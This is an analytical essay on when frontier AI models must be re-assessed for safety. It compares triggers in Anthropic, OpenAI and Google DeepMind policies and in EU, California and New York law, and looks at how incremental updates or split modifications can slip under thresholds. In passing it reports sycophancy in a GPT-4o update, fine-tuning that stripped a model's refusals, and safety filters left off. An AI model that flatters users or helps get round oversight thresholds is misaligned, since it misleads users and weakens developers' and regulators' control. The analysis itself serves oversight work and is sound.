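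A defender of the templates could reply that a narrow, dated claim is more honest than a broad one. The example argument by Feakins and colleagues begins with the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and supports it with measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. If the developer plans to change the model every month, a claim about its whole life covers checkpoints that don't exist yet. Wren's claim is much more modest, but a reader can tell which model it covers and when to stop relying on it. A developer could combine the two approaches by using one continuous record of development to support a series of short-term claims.

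A dated claim is only more honest if people act on the date. A company that depends on Wren won't want to stop using it on March 31, and the developer won't want to lose the customer, so both will be tempted to treat renewal as a formality. The developer can make this less likely by deciding in advance who will suspend access if the claim lapses, and letting that person do it without the sales department's agreement.

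## Re-assessment triggers in company policies and in law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with re-assessment triggers, which are the events, measurements or dates that require the company to re-examine a model's safety. The European Union, California and New York have also set triggers in law. Most of these rules depend on words such as "significantly" or "substantially", and the company that changed the model usually decides whether those words apply.

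### From multiples of compute to judgement

The first versions of the three policies measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, effective compute doubles for the same amount of training compute.

To see how often those rules would have required a new evaluation, suppose that effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy defines double the rate of progress as two years' growth in one year, so in this example effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

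| First policy | Increase that required a new evaluation | Time to reach it at 9 times a year | At 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned evaluations every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning that need little computing.

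In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its re-assessment interval from three months to six. Its teams had been spending their time on frequent evaluations instead of better ones, and Anthropic admitted that the latest round had finished three days late. The company also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because nobody could confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It kept the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers re-assessment until it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

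Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and the internal models that pose the greatest new risks. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days for an internal model whose risks "significantly exceed" those of earlier ones.

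The policy doesn't specify how large a difference must be to count as significant. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the internal model qualifies, which may be some time after employees begin using it. Anthropic can generally wait until the next Risk Report to disclose changes to its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the doubling rule with a list of situations that require testing, including the planned release of any frontier model and major changes in how people can use an existing one, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. An incremental update also requires testing if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but OpenAI can't tell whether it does without testing it first. The Decoder reports that the framework relies on scalable tests, which could be used for this initial check. In a newer document for regulators,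 OpenAI (2026) calls the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind replaced its multiples with the alert thresholds described earlier. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a model, and again for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The company decides what counts as meaningful or material.

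### Five kinds of trigger

These policies and laws use five kinds of trigger, and each can miss a dangerous change.

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Anthropic's three to six months | The model changes several times before the date |
| Computing used | OpenAI's former doubling rule | A new scaffold needs no training, and ten examples can remove refusals |
| Measured capability | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Nobody has run the right test, or the test is too easy to separate strong models |
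| Kind of change | OpenAI's rule on publishing weights | The change isn't on the list, or nobody notices it |
| Incident | California's reporting rule | Harm may have happened already, and somebody has to detect it |

Capability triggers are becoming harder to use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research have also become harder to measure.

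A scheduled re-assessment can also miss a fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off for those chats, and disclosed the gap in its next report in August. A daily automated check that the filters were running would have been far more useful than an earlier report deadline.

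### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider must assess and reduce the risks and keep the technical documentation up to date, but the Act doesn't list which model updates require a new assessment.

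Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A signatory writes a Model Report that justifies accepting the model's risks. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined", for instance by further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the company is making the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before it releases the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

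"Materially undermined" is a better test than a multiple of compute because it refers to the safety argument. A new system prompt could meet the test without any training. However, a company can apply the test only if it knows what the argument assumed, and the Code sets no figure for how much weaker the argument must become.

The Code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must find no materially different ways for the new model to cause systemic harm, and no known difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks for each risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company can then skip some steps, such as independent external evaluation.

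Light benchmarks are suitable for deciding when to re-assess a model only if they measure what has changed. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o might have scored no higher than its predecessor on tests of hacking and biology. Those scores would have been correct about systemic risk, but they would not have helped users because the tests don't measure sycophancy.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical model, pretrained with 10²⁶ operations, that would be more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

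Hardly any customer would reach this limit. The clinic's fine-tuning wouldn't, nor would the ten-example job that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The limit spares small firms requirements they couldn't meet, but it depends more on a modification's cost than on its danger. A company that crosses it has to document only its own modification.

The guidelines treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the five major GPT-4o updates would all belong to one model. The original provider remains responsible throughout, but a report that names only the model could describe any of several checkpoints.

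### California and New York

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company policies served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own rule, but one that sets a high threshold is less likely to be fined. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports but don't need a framework, so the public may never learn what they consider substantial.

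The law is more precise about computing, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If pretraining took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and three later runs took 0.5 × 10²⁵ each, the third run would bring the total to 10.5 × 10²⁵ and make the model a frontier model, even though that run was no larger than either of the previous two.

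SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. State officials revised it to follow California's law closely, so it also requires developers to publish a report for substantially modified models and does not define "substantially modified." The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

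None of these triggers would reliably have required a re-assessment after the system-prompt change behind Grok's extremist posts. Under the California rule, xAI could reasonably have argued that a few retired instructions did not make Grok a substantially modified model.

### How small updates add up

A developer that compares each version only with the last can pass any threshold without ever triggering it. Suppose a policy requires a new assessment when effective compute has grown fourfold, and each update multiplies it by 1.3. No single update comes close. Measured from the last full assessment, though, the total after *k* updates is 1.3ᵏ:

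1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 and 1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8

so the sixth update should trigger a new assessment. After 12 updates the model would be at about 23 times the original level. This can happen without any attempt to evade the rule, because frequent small releases are also a sensible way to develop software.

Measured capability has the same problem, made worse by chance. If a model solves 20% of 200 test exercises, the standard error of its score is

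√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4 points. An evaluator can't tell a real gain of 2 points from luck. After six such updates the model would have gained 12 points, which is easy to see, but only if somebody compares it with the version from before the first one.

The FDA's change control plans compare every version with the original device. The Code of Practice has a similar safeguard. It normally requires a reference model to have had a full assessment itself, so a developer can't rely on a chain of models, each judged similarly safe to the last.

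Anthropic's rule for separate analyses is weaker at catching gradual change. Under the rule, Anthropic compares a new model with all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. Each card can therefore raise the baseline for the next model, and ten small steps, each with its own card, might never require a separate analysis. The regular Risk Report partly makes up for this because it covers every public model, however small the last step was.

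Under the EU's one-third rule, a large modification could be split between companies so that neither exceeds the threshold. If one company modifies a model using 30% of the original's training compute and sells it to another, which modifies it further using the same amount, together they use 60%. Neither company exceeds one-third if regulators count their work separately.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

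In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that might be harder to argue about than "significant". Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th token in a text of *N* tokens, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

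and its perplexity is *e* to the power of *L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes a proposal for companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to wait at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. By OpenAI's figures, loss on internal code that the company keeps out of training was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

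Loss has advantages as a trigger. It changes smoothly, and a developer can measure it before months of post-training. Unlike raw compute, it also reflects improvements in algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone who prefers loss to compute for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it because it doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index because o1 gained much of its ability after pretraining.

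Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also tests on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. A shared secret test set, run by an outside body, would make the losses comparable but wouldn't solve the other problems.

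Because of the first objection, perplexity can't show when a model that keeps changing needs another assessment. The five GPT-4o updates all involved post-training. A customer's fine-tuning, a new scaffold and a memory store also come after pretraining, so they don't change the original model's pretraining loss. Perplexity could still help decide when a new pretrained model needs a full assessment.

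### The August report and the pace of change

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would meet it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of automated research. This threshold is unusual because a forecast can trigger it before anyone has measured the capability in a finished model.

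Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the period up to July 15. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the report's public conclusion that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version.

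METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but argues that the Risk Report understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the review. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI assistance, but called that figure a subjective estimate.

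The evidence is uneven. METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff, but did not try the unreleased models itself. The benchmark estimate was 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its overall judgement.

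With a range that wide, no benchmark could show whether the rate was above or below two. A better rule would specify what happens when the range includes the threshold. For example, Anthropic could have started the extra work once a crossing was plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

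Anthropic reached the same conclusion on November 10, 118 days after the date that the August report covered. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's financial filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the company's decision was about the trend across its models rather than this one model.

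Once Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, any Risk Report with important redactions on that model must go to an outside reviewer. A late decision can therefore delay the outside review.

Anthropic had also revised the definition on July 8, a week before the report's coverage date. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays steady. There are good reasons for the change, and Anthropic published it, but the company subject to the trigger can still rewrite it shortly before applying it.

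The faster pace also makes old reports less informative. A Risk Report may describe models as they were 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so the newest full report can describe models from seven months ago. If the pace of progress has doubled, as much progress happens in those seven months as used to happen in fourteen.

Anthropic's February report was out of date well before six months had passed. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it argued that the risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion even for those models, and the report did not cover the later Claude Mythos Preview.

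### Why not re-assess every release?

Developers have good reasons to resist a full assessment of every release. Testing every version for a rise in rare failures is expensive, and human experts cost far more than automated tests. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, long enough for several releases. Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that rushing evaluations also makes them worse.

Delaying an update can be dangerous. If someone publishes a way round a model's safeguards, users are at risk until the developer fixes the weakness. Anthropic's 2024 plans for stronger safeguards included quickly retraining its filters against new attacks. If each retrained filter had to wait for a three-month review, attackers would have three months to use a known weakness.

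The answer is to scale the work to the change. The Code of Practice already combines full assessments with lighter tests at trigger points that the company sets, such as dates, amounts of training compute or new tools. Anthropic allows one analysis to cover several similar models, and argues that less frequent Risk Reports can be more thorough. A workable scheme for a frontier developer might look like this:

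| Change | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that only blocks more answers | Check that it works and doesn't block urgent messages | Broader tests within a few days |
| A new system prompt or tool | Automated safety tests of the complete system | Watch for new failures and attempted misuse |
| A round of post-training | The full automated suite, compared with the last fully assessed version | Human testers examine a sample of releases |
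| A new pretrained model, published weights or learning during use | A full assessment, with outside reviewers | A new assessment by a fixed date |

Under this scheme, the developer could release the filter the same day. An urgent fix that retrains the model would need more caution, so the developer could use a temporary filter while it tests the new weights. If an update goes wrong, restoring the previous version is usually the quickest safe repair, since the developer has already tested it.

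Light tests can miss the same things every time, so a developer also needs a full assessment on a fixed date, even if no trigger has fired. That date should move closer when progress speeds up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes related speed limits for legislation, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. A review as long as METR's 11 weeks would just fit within 90 days if the reviewers could start on the first day and someone had already defined "much stronger".
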